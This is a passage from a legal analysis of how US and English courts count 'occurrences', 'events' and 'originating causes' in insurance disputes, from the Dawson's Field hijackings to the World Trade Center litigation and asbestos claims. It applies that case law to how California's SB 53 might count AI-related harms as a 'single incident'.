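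The 400 thefts by one AI model are closer to *EOTT*, because a single attacker drew up the list of targets. A state that wants to count them as one incident could therefore cite the case. But *EOTT* depends on a scheme, and "scheme" is one of the words California's legislators removed from SB 53.

### How far back can a cause go?

The main objection to the cause test is that every cause has an earlier cause, so someone who looks back far enough can join almost any set of losses. An insurer tried this after burglars emptied two vaults at a cannabis business in Oakland, California, in June 2020, during the unrest that followed George Floyd's murder. The business claimed over $2.5 million, and its policy paid up to $600,000 per occurrence for stolen stock. The insurer argued that the breakdown of public order was the single cause. The business replied that on this theory an arson, a theft and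 an act of vandalism by three unconnected groups on one college campus would all be one occurrence called "rampant crime".

In *Apex Solutions, Inc. v. Falls Lake Insurance Management Company, Inc.* (2024), the California Court of Appeal declined to view the burglary so broadly. To prevent "limitless bundling", it held that a single cause must be so closely linked in time and space that the average person would see a single event. The two break-ins still met this test because they were about 40 minutes apart in one building and the evidence suggested that one group had planned both. The business said that different people had opened the second vault, but to the court it mattered only whether the burglars were working together.

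The phrase about bundling comes from Illinois, where courts have limited the cause test in two ways. Under the first, losses are separate if each results from a "separate and intervening human act", a rule quoted in *Variations on a Theme* by IRMI, a publisher of insurance reference works. The second applies to a continuing failure to act, such as leaving a dangerous pit unfenced. Proskauer's *Illinois Appellate Court Examines Number of Occurrences* explains that courts may then ask how close the injuries were in time and place. In the case that established this, two boys died in such a pit and nobody could tell how far apart in time the accidents were. The insurer had to prove that the deaths were one occurrence and could not, so the court counted two.

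California's limit is hard to reconcile with *EOTT*. The California Court of Appeal said it was following that decision, but an average person would probably not see 653 thefts over 11 months as one event, even if a gang had organized them all. Both rulings come from intermediate appeals courts, so neither overrides the other. A California judge counting a long series of planned attacks could find support for treating them as one event or as many.

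### Two walls in a rainstorm

New York's test starts from the event and does not require a single cause behind it. In 1947 the Arthur A. Johnson Corporation and its partners were extending subway platforms in Manhattan. They dug a trench in front of two adjoining buildings and put up a temporary cinder-block wall to protect each basement. On August 26, after 3.52 inches of rain, the first wall gave way at 5:10 p.m. and the second at 6:00 p.m. The insurer paid its $50,000 limit for one accident. If the collapses counted as two accidents, it owed another $19,939.

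Conway found two accidents. Nobody suggested that the first wall's collapse had caused the second's, and it may even have relieved the pressure on the second wall. The rain, which the insurer blamed, did no harm until the walls broke. He added that nobody would have doubted there were two accidents if the walls had stood blocks apart.

The argument for this test is that it matches everyday usage. Conway asked what an ordinary person buying insurance would expect "accident" to mean. He stressed that he was interpreting a policy, not a statute, so a court could not simply apply his conclusion to a statute. Still, the New York courts that may have to interpret "single incident" are used to asking whether something was one event.

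The objection is that people can look at the same facts and see different events. Both sides in the New York case agreed on all the facts, and the judges still split. Judge Van Voorhis thought that the flood was one event, like an explosion, and warned that lawyers could find something like two walls whenever several people suffered damage. Judge Burke agreed that the insurer had to pay, but only because of an extra clause in the policy. Without it, he would have found one accident. Conway's examples of the approach are also hard to reconcile. A hotel fire that destroyed many guests' property was one accident, but an oil well's on-and-off eruptions over 50 hours, which threw waste onto different neighbors as the wind changed, were more than one.

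Time alone does not explain the results either. The New York walls fell 50 minutes apart and counted as two accidents, while the Oakland vault break-ins were about 40 minutes apart and counted as one occurrence. But the burglars appeared to be carrying out one plan, whereas the walls had only the contractor and the weather in common.

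## Event, originating cause and unifying factor in English law

In the Oakland case, two break-ins counted as one occurrence partly because they appeared to be planned together. An English court would first look at how the contract groups losses, because a shared plan may be enough under one wording but not another. English law has no default test for counting. London insurers usually write an aggregation clause that requires a link between losses, such as "one event" or "one originating cause", and the judge decides what that link means and whether the losses share it.

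American courts often settle doubts in the policyholder's favor. English judges read aggregation clauses without leaning toward a broad or a narrow meaning, according to Andrews (2022), in *Spire Healthcare Limited v Royal & Sun Alliance Insurance Limited*. They also normally follow earlier decisions on the same standard wording, so the common phrases have fairly settled meanings and can be ranked from narrow to wide. American courts do not have to follow English ones, but the ranking helps show how wide "single incident" might be.

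### What happened and why it happened

London insurance policies use two main families of wording to group claims, according to the law firm BLG (2007). One uses "event" or "occurrence", which English courts generally treat as synonyms, and the other uses "cause" or "originating cause". Lord Mustill explained the difference in *Axa Reinsurance (UK) Plc v Field* (1996), where an insurer had sold policies that grouped claims by originating cause, but its reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, grouped them by event. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the two terms did not mean the same thing.

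For Lord Mustill, an event happens at a particular time and place and in a particular way. A cause is less confined and can be a continuing state of affairs or the absence of something. He thought the drafters had chosen the word "originating" to open up "the widest possible search for a unifying factor", meaning something in the history of the losses that links them. Andrews quotes a later judge who said more simply that an event is what happened and a cause is why it happened. If faulty wiring in a hotel starts fires in January, April and September, there are three events but one originating cause.

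The Court of Appeal had already read "event" narrowly in *Caudle and Others v Sharp; Grove v Sharp* (1995). An underwriter, Outhwaite, had taken on 32 reinsurance contracts exposed to asbestos claims without properly assessing the risk. His own reinsurance grouped losses "arising out of one event". The court held that his repeated negligence over a long period of ignorance was not a single event. It contrasted the Hundred Years War with a particular hurricane.

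Courts have since required three things before they group losses under "one event", which Fenchurch Law lists in a note on a ruling about respiratory illness after the September 11 attacks:

- The losses have a common factor that can properly be called an event.
- The event caused the losses, though the link can be looser than proximate cause.
- The event is not too remote from the losses.

Outhwaite's ignorance did not meet the first requirement. It helped cause all the losses, but it was a state of mind that lasted through 32 separate transactions.

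### Three airliners on a desert airstrip

English courts decide whether something is one event using a method from a 1972 arbitration over hijacked airliners. In September 1970, the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine (PFLP) hijacked four airliners. It blew up one in Cairo soon after landing. It took the other three to Dawson's Field, an airstrip in Jordan, and threatened to destroy them unless several governments released PFLP prisoners. On September 12, after negotiations stalled, it blew up all three.

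The planes' insurers had reinsurance that grouped losses arising out of one event. The arbitrator was Kerr (1972), in *Dawson's Field and Cairo Excess Loss Reinsurances*. He imagined an informed observer at the airstrip and asked how much unity the observer would see in four respects, now known as the "unities":

- **Time:** The planes were destroyed within ten minutes of one another.
- **Place:** They stood close together.
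- **Cause:** Explosives and fire destroyed all three.
- **Intentions:** The hijackers had made a single decision to blow them up together.

Kerr found one event. The charges in the Swissair plane went off slightly later than the others, and someone may have had to set them off with gunfire, but he thought the delay made no difference. Nobody argued that the plane in Cairo belonged to the same event.

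He admitted that the answer depends on the observer's position. If a submarine attacks a convoy, the crews will regard each sinking as a separate occurrence, but an admiral at headquarters might see the whole attack as one occurrence.

The reinsurers' more dangerous argument was that the planes were lost when the PFLP hijacked them. Kerr disagreed, because the planes were undamaged and the hijackers would probably have released them in return for the prisoners. But he said that if the hijackings had been the losses, he could not have grouped them, because different people had seized the planes in widely separated places. The PFLP had planned the September 6 hijackings together, but Kerr held that a plan cannot by itself be an event. The losses of the three planes therefore counted as one event only because he found that the planes were lost when they were blown up, not when they were hijacked.

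### An invasion as one occurrence

In *Kuwait Airways v Kuwait Insurance* (1996), Mr Justice Rix applied the unities on a larger scale. Iraqi forces invaded Kuwait on August 2, 1990, and controlled its airport by mid-morning. By August 8 they had flown 14 of Kuwait Airways' planes to Iraq, and a fifteenth, which could not fly at first, left later. The airline's war-risks policy grouped losses by occurrence, and the insurers argued there was only one occurrence.

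Rix agreed with them. *Aioi Nissay Dowa Insurance Company Ltd v Heraldglen Ltd & Ors* (Field, 2013) sets out his reasoning. The airline lost all 15 planes when the Iraqis captured the airport, so the later departures did not matter. The planes were in one place, the same peril struck them all, and the invaders meant to take the whole fleet. Rix described the occurrence as the successful invasion of Kuwait or, at its narrowest, the capture of the fleet.

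Rix also refined Kerr's method. The observer stands in the policyholder's position and looks at the true facts, even if people at the time misunderstood them. The kind of risk the policy covers also affects how large an occurrence can be, and Rix thought a policy covering war justified a broad description.

A British Airways plane was at the same airport when the Iraqis arrived. It stayed there and was destroyed months later, during the fighting to free Kuwait. In *Scott v Copenhagen Re* (2003), the Court of Appeal refused to group its loss with those of the Kuwait Airways fleet. Rix, by then an appeal judge, wrote that the unities help a court organize the facts, but that the court must still use its judgment. This makes the method flexible, but two reasonable judges can reach different answers, and an appeal court will usually let the first judge's answer stand.

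### When a decision is an event

In *Sky UK Limited & Anor v Riverstone Managing Agency Limited & Ors*, Popplewell (2024) rejected the idea that a decision can never be an event, although Kerr's remark about plans might suggest this. During construction of a building for the broadcaster Sky, water got into the timber roof after a decision not to use a temporary roof. Sky had to bear the first £150,000 of "any one event". The insurers argued that each damaged section of the roof was a separate event. With 100 damaged sections, Sky could have had to bear £15 million.

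Popplewell held that "event" in this clause meant the cause of the damage, not the damage itself, partly because the policy used a different word, "loss", for its ordinary deductible. He also thought that defective design could cause damage in many places over a long time, and that Sky and its insurers were unlikely to have wanted a new deductible each time. He upheld the trial judge's finding that the decision about the temporary roof was one event, since people can make a decision at a particular time and place and in a particular way. He quoted a ruling on pandemic losses, which adds that a decision usually causes losses only when someone carries it out.

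This is a state's best argument from English law for treating the 400 thefts as one event. The attacker gave the model the list of firms once, and no human had to do anything afterwards. Kerr also noted that the PFLP meant its explosives to destroy all three planes without further human action. But those planes blew up side by side within minutes, while the thefts took three months and hit 400 firms. SB 53 also requires the incident to involve a model doing one of the things on its list. The attacker's instruction alone would not qualify, so the state would have to argue that the model's entire run was the incident.

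Insurers and policyholders can avoid some of this uncertainty by agreeing in advance how to count events. One clause in Sky's policy treated all damage from storms, floods and certain other causes within 72 consecutive hours as a single event. The policyholder chose when each period started, but the periods could not overlap. The insurers cited this clause as evidence that "event" meant damage. Popplewell gave the clause little weight because it came from catastrophe reinsurance and the drafters had not adapted it to the policy.

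A dispute over aircraft stranded in Russia could have tested these ideas on a much larger scale. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Russian airlines kept planes owned by foreign leasing companies. Butcher (2025), in *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims*, held that the owners lost them on March 10, 2022, when Russia banned their export. According to the High Court's summary of the ruling (2025), there were 147 aircraft, with a total insured value, including engines, of over $4.5 billion. On the reasoning in *Sky*, the export ban could be the event, and it would matter less that several airlines held the planes.

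But the main disputes were about which cover applied, what had caused the losses, and when. The summary does not mention a dispute over the number of occurrences. The largest claimant, AerCap, had war-risks cover with an aggregate limit of $1.2 billion, however many occurrences there were. Butcher used the Kuwait Airways decision to work out when a loss falls within a policy's period, not to count losses.

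In March 2026 the Court of Appeal gave three insurers permission to appeal. The barristers' chambers 7KBW (2026) reports that the issues include whether the planes were a total loss. The law firm Stewarts says that related claims, under policies taken out by the Russian airlines, were listed for trial in late 2026 and that Russian law will govern them, so they are unlikely to change the English tests.

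### What makes acts "related"

Some clauses group related acts without requiring a single event or an originating cause. The courts then have to decide what must connect the acts.

In *Lloyds TSB v Lloyds Bank Group* (2003), companies in the TSB group had paid more than £125 million to about 22,000 customers after their salespeople gave them bad pension advice. No claim exceeded £35,000, but the deductible was £1 million per claim. The policy treated claims as one if they resulted from a single act or omission "or related series of acts or omissions". TSB argued that its failure to train and supervise its salespeople linked all the claims.

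The House of Lords ruled against TSB. The relevant act was the bad advice to each customer, because that was what made the company liable to them. Lord Hoffmann held that acts form a "related series" only if together they cause each of the claims. Suppose one pharmacist mislabels a batch of medicine, another fails to check it, and ten patients fall ill. Both mistakes contributed to every illness, so they are related in this sense. Bad advice to one TSB customer did not contribute to another's loss. The insurers therefore owed nothing, although the companies had made much the same mistake thousands of times.

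*AIG Europe v Woodman* (2017) concerned a wider clause in a solicitors' policy, which covered "similar acts or omissions in a series of related matters or transactions". A law firm had handled money for people investing in holiday developments in Turkey and Morocco. The investors claimed that the firm had released their money to the developers before they had proper security. The 214 investors' claims totalled more than £10 million, and the policy paid up to £3 million per claim.

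Under this clause, the acts only had to be similar, but the transactions had to be related. The trial judge took this to mean that the transactions had to depend on one another, and the Court of Appeal required an "intrinsic" relationship. The Supreme Court rejected both formulas and held that the transactions only had to fit together in some way. Investments in the same development fitted together because the investors had put money into a common project under one trust. The Turkish and Moroccan investments did not fit with each other because they involved different sites, different investors and separate trusts. It was not enough that the same solicitors had made similar mistakes for the same group of developers.

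The 400 thefts would be separate under the pensions ruling, because a theft from one firm normally does nothing to cause another firm's loss. If the model used passwords from each firm to break into the next, some of the thefts might form a related series, but the earlier ones would still not depend on the later ones. Grouping the thefts is more likely to succeed under the solicitors' clause, because the methods were similar and the stolen passwords would help to show that the thefts fitted together. If only the attacker's list connected them, the result would be less certain.

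### One surgeon and hundreds of patients

The *Spire* case shows how much further "originating cause" reaches. Ian Paterson, a breast surgeon, operated on patients without their informed consent for about 14 years, including at two private hospitals run by Spire. Some patients needed a mastectomy, but he left tissue behind, exposing them to a risk that the cancer would return. Others did not need the surgery he gave them, and he had falsely reported their test results, apparently to earn fees. About 750 former patients brought claims against Paterson, Spire and the public health trust that employed him.

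The claims cost Spire a little over £37 million. Its policy paid up to £20 million overall, but only up to £10 million for all claims from "one source or original cause", which courts treat as equivalent to "originating cause". Spire argued that the incomplete operations and the unnecessary ones had different causes, so it could recover £20 million. The trial judge agreed.

Andrews, writing for the Court of Appeal, reversed the decision and applied the £10 million limit. She wrote that the judge noticed what the claims had in common but then concentrated on their differences. The unifying factor could be Paterson himself, his dishonesty, his practice of operating without informed consent or his disregard for patients' welfare. His motives made no difference to Spire's liability. She compared him to an incompetent surgeon who misses one patient's fracture, botches another's operation and gives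 a third the wrong aftercare instructions. All three injuries can be traced to the surgeon's incompetence, although the mistakes are different.

When several people make the same mistake, there may be several originating causes, even though one person's varied mistakes can have a single cause. Andrews cited *Cox v Bankside* (1995), in which three underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, had each misunderstood their business in the same way. Each underwriter's negligence was a separate originating cause.

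An originating cause can also be too remote or too vague. In a 2018 case, insurers wanted to group claims about an unsafe building structure with claims that the architect's designs lacked details the builders needed. The judge thought "poor initial design" was too general to explain both. Andrews accepted that one person's behavior might sometimes be too vague as well, but did not think Paterson's was.

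An originating cause can be a weakness that people exploit independently, not just a person or a plan. CMS's *Reinsurance* describes a dispute over 18 months of theft and vandalism, probably by people acting independently. Under a clause about "any one event", the reinsurers could have treated each act as separate. But the policy referred to "one source or original cause", and the Court of Appeal accepted that the losses had one in the port authority's failure to adequately protect other people's equipment in its care. The fuel thefts by independent drivers in Florida would probably also have had a common originating cause, the programming error that the drivers exploited.

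### Where "single incident" belongs

The following order is approximate, because some clauses group acts and others group events or causes. The last column applies each phrase to the 400 thefts, assuming that only the attacker's list and the model connect them.

| Phrase, from narrowest to widest | What must link the losses | The 400 thefts |
|---|---|---|
| "Each loss" | Nothing; each lost item counts separately | 400 |
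| "Single act or omission" | One act that creates the liability | Probably 400 |
| "Related series of acts or omissions" | Acts that together caused each claim | Probably 400 |
| "One event" or "one occurrence" | Something that happened at a particular time and place, in a particular way | Probably many |
| "Single incident" | Probably the same as for "one event" | Probably many |
| "Similar acts or omissions in a series of related matters or transactions" | Similar acts in dealings that fit together | Uncertain |
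| "Originating cause" or "one source or original cause" | A common reason for the losses, if it is not too remote | One |

"Single incident" is similar in meaning to "one event" because an incident is normally something that happens rather than the reason it happens. The arbitrators in the *Aioi* dispute gave "incident" and "event" much the same meaning when they described the attacks on the World Trade Center's two towers as "two incidents" and counted two events. "Arising from" in SB 53 also works like "arising out of" in an event clause.

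It would be difficult to place "single incident" much further down the table, because California's legislators removed the words "scheme, or course of conduct", which are closer to an originating cause than to an event. An English judge would be unlikely to treat Paterson's 14 years of surgery as one incident under an insurance policy that used the phrase "single incident".

The size of an incident is more open to argument. Rix described the occurrence in Kuwait broadly because the policy covered war, and a judge could take a similar view of a law about catastrophes. The officials who receive incident reports are also more like Kerr's admiral than like the crew of one ship. These arguments would help to group attacks on 30 hospitals in one night as one incident, but they would be weaker for thefts spread over three months.

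## The World Trade Center attacks: one occurrence or two

American and English tribunals have both had to decide whether the attacks on the World Trade Center were one occurrence or two. On September 11, 2001, hijackers flew one airliner into the North Tower at 8:46 a.m. and another into the South Tower about 16 minutes later, and both towers collapsed that morning. Nobody disputed these facts, but some insurers had to pay for one occurrence and others for two.

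### A lease and some unfinished paperwork

In the spring of 2001, the developer Larry Silverstein's company, Silverstein Properties, won the bidding for a 99-year lease of the World Trade Center from its owner, the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey. The lease required the company to insure the buildings. Its broker, Willis, arranged a primary layer of cover and 11 layers above it with about two dozen insurers, who together promised roughly $3.5 billion per occurrence. The loss was far larger, so the number of occurrences would decide whether Silverstein could recover that sum once or twice, as Walker (2003) explained in *World Trade Center Properties v. Hartford Fire Insurance Company*.

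When the lease closed on July 24, most of the insurers had signed only "binders", which are temporary contracts that provide cover until the insurer issues a final policy. Only Allianz is known to have issued a final policy by September 11. A binder leaves out most of the terms, so a court has to work out which terms the parties meant to include. Under New York law, the best evidence is usually a policy form that the parties exchanged while negotiating.

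Two forms mattered most. Willis had sent many of the insurers its own form, WilProp, as a starting point. It defined an occurrence as all losses "attributable directly or indirectly to one cause or to one series of similar causes", no matter how long the losses took or how large an area they covered. Travelers, which joined the primary layer, insisted on using its own form, which did not define an occurrence.

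The broad WilProp definition was meant to help the policyholder. Walker noted that until the attacks, Silverstein had an interest in keeping the number of occurrences low, because each one carried a deductible. Royal, one of the insurers, expected deductibles of $500,000 or $1 million, according to an internal memo. WilProp might have saved Silverstein a few million dollars after a run of small fires, but after September 11 it could cost him up to $3.5 billion. Travelers, by contrast, could have to pay twice under the form it had insisted on.

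Neither side seems to have given the point much thought beforehand. Willis compared the two forms that summer and sent Travelers a list of more than 76 differences, which did not include the missing definition of "occurrence."

### What three insurers had agreed to

SR International, part of the reinsurer Swiss Re, sued in October 2001 for a ruling that there had been one loss, and Silverstein countersued for a ruling that there had been more than one. The first decisions on WilProp concerned Hartford, Royal and St. Paul, which all said their binders incorporated it.

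Silverstein replied that these insurers had agreed to "follow the form". In a large layered program, one insurer usually negotiates the wording and the others accept it. Here, Travelers was the insurer negotiating the wording. In his September 2002 ruling in *SR International Business Insurance Co. Ltd. v. World Trade Center Properties LLC*, Martin accepted that without the attacks, all the insurers might have ended up with policies that left "occurrence" undefined. But he held this irrelevant because the question was what they had agreed to by September 11.

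For that, he went through each insurer's emails and binders. Hartford's underwriter had crossed out a reference to a policy form "as to be advised" and written "as quoted", and the only form anyone had sent him was WilProp. St. Paul's underwriter had committed her company to $30 million of cover by emailing a policy number, apparently without reviewing WilProp. St. Paul still got the benefit of the definition, because someone who accepts a written offer accepts its terms even without reading them.

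Once the WilProp definition applied, it was easy to count the attacks as one occurrence. Silverstein conceded that the insurers' reading of the definition was the most reasonable, and defended the alternative only in a footnote quoting a professor. Martin wrote that an ordinary businessman would have no doubt that the two crashes were one series of similar causes. He also said he could not consider the public interest in rebuilding the site.

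The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, affirmed his decision in September 2003. Walker, writing for the court, held that two deliberate crashes 16 minutes apart under one coordinated plan were "at the least" a series of similar causes, so no reasonable jury could find two occurrences under WilProp. Because a series was enough to make the crashes one occurrence, the court did not have to decide whether the plan made them a single cause.

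The three insurers provided only a small share of the cover: Hartford had promised $32 million, Royal about $50.4 million and St. Paul $30 million. GlobeSt's *Jury Must Decide Occurrence Issue* (2003) also puts their total at $112 million, about 3% of the cover. The ruling mattered more for the other insurers that could show they had signed on the basis of WilProp.

### Why the undefined word went to a jury

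Silverstein also asked for a ruling that Travelers owed two payments. He argued that New York courts had already settled the meaning of "occurrence" as the direct physical cause of a loss, and that there were two occurrences because two planes had hit two buildings. He relied mainly on the case that gave New York its unfortunate-event test, in which two basement walls fell 50 minutes apart in a rainstorm.

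Walker refused for several reasons. The case of the walls concerned liability insurance, which covers what a policyholder owes to other people. In such cases, a court has no reason to look for a cause earlier than the policyholder's own negligence, and counting a separate occurrence for each victim helps ensure that all of them are compensated. Property insurance covers the policyholder's own buildings against outside dangers such as fires and attacks, so the occurrence may be the danger itself. Walker also found no New York case that used the immediate physical cause to count occurrences.

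The closest precedent was *Newmont Mines* (1986), in which heavy snow brought down two parts of a roof several days apart. The trial judge had told the jury to find one occurrence if the collapses were "a single, continuous event or incident", and two if they were separate events or incidents "not causally related". The jury found two, and the Second Circuit upheld both the verdict and the instruction. Walker concluded that a jury should decide the number of occurrences, and that it could consider what the parties had said and done while negotiating and how the insurance industry normally used the word "occurrence".

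The argument for one occurrence was that the crashes were two stages in the destruction of the World Trade Center. One group had organized the hijackings so that both planes would hit the same complex, held under one lease, on the same morning. Travelers also argued that the parties had been thinking about attacks rather than impacts, because the broker's submission to insurers expressly listed terrorist attack as a danger to be covered. A Travelers underwriter testified that the industry treats all loss from an "overriding cause" as a single occurrence.

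The case for two occurrences rested on the physical facts. Each plane hit a different building at a different time, and neither crash caused the other. If the second hijacking had failed, only the North Tower would have fallen. Silverstein could also point out that the towers collapsed half an hour apart, not much less than the gap between the collapses of the two basement walls.

Asking what would have happened otherwise supports both answers. Only one tower would have been destroyed without the second plane, which suggests two occurrences, but neither would have been destroyed without the plot, which suggests one. The disagreement is over whether a plan is part of what happened or only the reason it happened, and the word "occurrence" can be read either way.

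### Two juries and about $4.6 billion

The first trial, in the spring of 2004, was largely about paperwork. *Second Circuit Affirms Trial Court in World Trade Center Suit* (2006), published by Simpson Thacher, Swiss Re's law firm in the case, reports that the jury found for six insurers and against three on April 29. On May 3 it also found for Swiss Re. Because Swiss Re had provided a quarter of the coverage, the verdict was worth nearly $900 million to the company.

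The appeals court had already decided what the WilProp form meant. The jury found that all but three of the insurers in the trial had followed that form, according to Hamilton (2007) in *Insurance Coverage Observer*. News reports described these verdicts as findings that the attacks were a single occurrence, which is right about the result but not about the question the jury decided.

The second trial covered nine insurers that could not prove they had relied on WilProp, according to Insurance Journal's *Jury Rules WTC Attacks Were Two Events* (2004). They included Travelers, Allianz and Zurich American. In December 2004, after 11 days of deliberation, the jury found that the attacks were two occurrences. PropertyCasualty360's *WTC Jury Finds Attacks Are Two Events* (2004) puts the nine insurers' share at $1.132 billion of the $3.55 billion program. Insurance Times puts the other 15 insurers'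 share at $2.42 billion.

| Insurers | Cover per occurrence | Occurrences | Most they could owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 liable for one attack | $2.42 billion | 1 | $2.42 billion |
| Nine in the second trial | $1.13 billion | 2 | $2.26 billion |
| All 24 | $3.55 billion | | $4.68 billion |

The usual figure for Silverstein's total entitlement is about $4.6 billion, which roughly matches this sum. The trade publication Claims Journal attributes the whole amount to the first verdict, but the total depends on both verdicts. If every insurer had used WilProp, he could have recovered at most $3.55 billion. If none had, and the second jury's answer had applied to all of them, the maximum would have been $7.1 billion.

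The lack of a definition does not fully explain why the nine insurers lost, because Walker mentions that two of them had their own forms, which defined an occurrence. Industrial Risk Insurers grouped loss "arising out of or caused by one event", and Allianz, in its final policy, grouped any "series of losses, disasters or casualties arising out of one event". If those forms governed their cover at the trial, as seems likely, the jury found two occurrences even where the text expressly allowed it to group a series of losses. Juries do not give reasons for their verdicts, so nobody can tell whether this one was persuaded by the separate crashes or by evidence of what the parties had intended.

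Silverstein appealed, arguing that he was entitled to two payments as a matter of law and that the conflicting results must have come from a mistake. The Second Circuit upheld both verdicts in October 2006. In a passage quoted by Claims Journal, the judges wrote that the forms were "designed with different interests in mind" and had unsurprisingly produced different results. They added that the parties were at various stages of negotiation when the attacks happened.

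### Two hijackings under an English clause

Companies in the London insurance market also argued for years over whether the attacks were one event or two, but mostly in confidential arbitrations. According to CMS, an English court first considered the question in the 2013 *Aioi* case.

That dispute was about the liabilities of American Airlines, United Airlines and the two companies that had screened their passengers, Globe and Huntleigh. Their insurers had bought reinsurance, and two of the reinsurers, Heraldglen and Advent, had in turn reinsured part of their risk with Aioi. For each loss, Aioi's contracts paid the amount above the first $100,000, up to a limit that ranged from $1 million to $3 million depending on the contract. A "loss" included a series of occurrences "arising out of one event". Heraldglen had settled all the claims it received on the basis that there were two events.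 Aioi said there had been only one, so it would have paid a single limit under each contract.

Three arbitrators applied the four "unities" and found two events:

- **Intentions:** Al Qaeda had coordinated the hijackings but, as in the Dawson's Field arbitration, the plot was not itself an event.
- **Cause:** There were two successful hijackings of two aircraft.
- **Time:** The arbitrators looked at the whole period from check-in to the collapse of each tower. Death and injury lasted 134 minutes in the case of the first plane and between 72 and 76 minutes in the case of the second.
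- **Place:** The towers belonged to one complex, but they "did not stand or fall together".

The arbitrators' choice of period probably helped Heraldglen. Someone who started watching at 8:46 would have seen two crashes in quick succession at one site. The arbitrators began at the airport because the claims were against airlines and security companies, whose alleged failures came before takeoff. The hijackers of the two planes had passed through separate checkpoints run by different companies. These details would have mattered little to the owner of the buildings.

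The arbitrators then checked their answer against the other two hijackings that morning, in which one plane crashed into the Pentagon and the other into a field in Pennsylvania. Nobody had suggested that all four hijackings were one event, although they belonged to the same plot. The arbitrators thought it would be strange to combine only the two New York crashes and count three events.

Relying on the plan alone to count occurrences is a serious problem, because the plan covered all four planes. Silverstein's insurers did not face this problem because their policies covered only the World Trade Center complex, not everything the plot targeted.

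Aioi appealed. Its lawyer argued that "event" should have a broad meaning, because a clause in catastrophe reinsurance exists to combine the losses from one catastrophe. The lawyer compared the case to one in which a judge had treated the invasion of Kuwait as one occurrence. Field was not persuaded that the arbitrators had read the clause too narrowly. He also rejected the complaint that they had ignored the terrorists' purpose, because they had considered the plot and decided that it did not outweigh the two separate hijackings. He observed that when one plane struck did not depend on when the other did.

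However, his ruling is weaker authority for "two events" than it looks, because an English court can overturn an arbitration award on a point of law but not because it would have weighed the facts differently. Field held only that the arbitrators had applied the right law and could reasonably have reached their conclusion. Another panel might have found one event, and he might have had to uphold that too.

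### Ten thousand claims over dust

Three years later, in *Simmonds v Gammell* (2016), a court upheld an award that treated the attacks as a single event. About 10,000 police officers, firefighters, construction workers and others claimed that, during the clean-up of the site, the Port Authority had negligently exposed them to dust without proper protective equipment. A Lloyd's syndicate that insured the Port Authority had reinsurance with another syndicate, which paid up to $1.5 million for each loss above $1 million. A series of liabilities "arising from one event" counted as one loss. The reinsurers were liable if the claims together counted as one loss.

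They argued that the common factor in the illnesses was the Port Authority's negligence during the clean-up, not the attacks. HSF Kramer's *WTC and aggregation* (2016) reports that most of the arbitrators rejected this and that Sir Jeremy Cooke dismissed the appeal. Burns, who represented the winning side, explains the reasoning in *9/11 Reinsurance Aggregation*. The attacks only had to be a significant cause of the illnesses, and Cooke thought it "obvious" that the dust had come from the destruction of the towers. It didn't matter that the negligence that made the Port Authority liable happened later and had nothing to do with the hijackers.

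The headline of Litigation Letter's *Commercial Court upholds arbitrators’ finding that 9/11 attack was a single event* is weak evidence that Cooke disagreed with Field. The argument that Burns describes was about whether to count the attacks or the negligence, not about whether there had been one attack or two. The reinsurers had little reason to raise the second question. With 10,000 claims, each of two events would probably have produced a loss above $1 million, so the reinsurers could have owed two limits instead of one. It would also have been hard to say which tower a worker's dust came from.

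*Simmonds* is more useful for showing how far harm can spread from an event and still count as part of it. The workers fell ill after the attacks, from exposure during a long clean-up and through someone else's carelessness, but their claims still counted as one loss.

### What a shared plan can do

The number of occurrences in the attacks depended on the wording of the contract. Under the WilProp form, the shared plan and similar methods made the attacks one occurrence so clearly that no jury was needed. Under the English event clause, the shared plan was relevant but could not outweigh the two separate hijackings. Where the contract left "occurrence" undefined, the shared plan was one piece of evidence for a jury to consider, along with the emails and trade custom.

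Like "occurrence" in the Travelers form, "single incident" is undefined, but there are no emails between a broker and an underwriter to explain it. The nearest equivalent is the drafting history, which shows that California's legislators cut wording that was closer to WilProp's definition of "occurrence" than the phrase they kept.

The number of incidents would not matter for an attack on the scale of September 11, since the casualties at each tower alone would far exceed the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would matter if two teams used an AI model to prepare chemical attacks on neighboring stations and killed 30 people at each, 16 minutes apart. A state could cite *Newmont Mines*, where the jury instruction used "event" and "incident" interchangeably, and argue that one plan made the attacks a single continuous incident. The developer could cite the same instruction and argue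 that neither attack caused the other. A court could accept either argument based on the World Trade Center decisions alone.

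## One source, many victims: asbestos, defective products and institutional abuse

The two attacks on the World Trade Center were part of one plan and hit the same target on the same morning. People made ill by asbestos, by contrast, usually breathed the fibers in different workplaces over several decades, and often the only link between them is the company that sold the product. Courts disagree about whether that link is enough to make their injuries one occurrence. They have similar disagreements about defective goods and about institutions that failed to stop someone from abusing children.

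### Owens-Illinois and the decision to sell

From 1948 to 1958, the glassmaker Owens-Illinois made and sold Kaylo, a heat insulation that contained asbestos. Thousands of people later sued. Most said they had breathed the fibers by 1958, but their illnesses typically became apparent more than 20 years later.

From 1963 to 1977, Owens-Illinois had insurance from Aetna that paid only when an occurrence cost more than a deductible, which was $100,000 until September 1971 and $250,000 after that. No claimant had yet won more than the deductible. If each claim counted as a separate occurrence, Aetna would pay nothing. If all the claims counted as one occurrence, Owens-Illinois would pay one deductible and Aetna would pay the rest, up to a limit that was $20 million in 1972.

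Hogan (1984), in *Owens-Illinois, Inc. v. Aetna Casualty & Surety Co*, found one occurrence. He was a federal trial judge in Washington, D.C., and he got there in four steps:

1. The policies grouped all injuries from exposure to "substantially the same general conditions", and they capped what Aetna owed per occurrence however many people sued. Hogan concluded that he had to count causes, not claimants.
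2. He looked for the circumstance behind the claims and found it in the manufacture and sale of Kaylo. Every claimant alleged at least one exposure to it.
3. He checked this against the limit. A $20 million limit per occurrence would have been pointless if each claimant was an occurrence, because nobody could imagine one person's claim reaching it.
4. He asked what Owens-Illinois could reasonably have expected. A deductible on every claim would have taken away the protection that the company had paid for.

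Aetna wanted evidence about when, where and for how long each person had come into contact with asbestos. Hogan refused, partly because collecting it for thousands of people would be an "administrative nightmare". He also treated the sale as the occurrence, so it made no difference whether a claimant had worked in a shipyard or a power station.

The result is odd because Owens-Illinois sold its Kaylo business in 1958, five years before the earliest of these policies began, so the single occurrence was over before the insurance started. The company could still claim because Hogan also held that a policy applied if it was in force at any point between a person's first exposure and when the illness appeared. He counted occurrences by looking at the company's sales of Kaylo, but used the progress of the disease to decide which years' policies had to pay.

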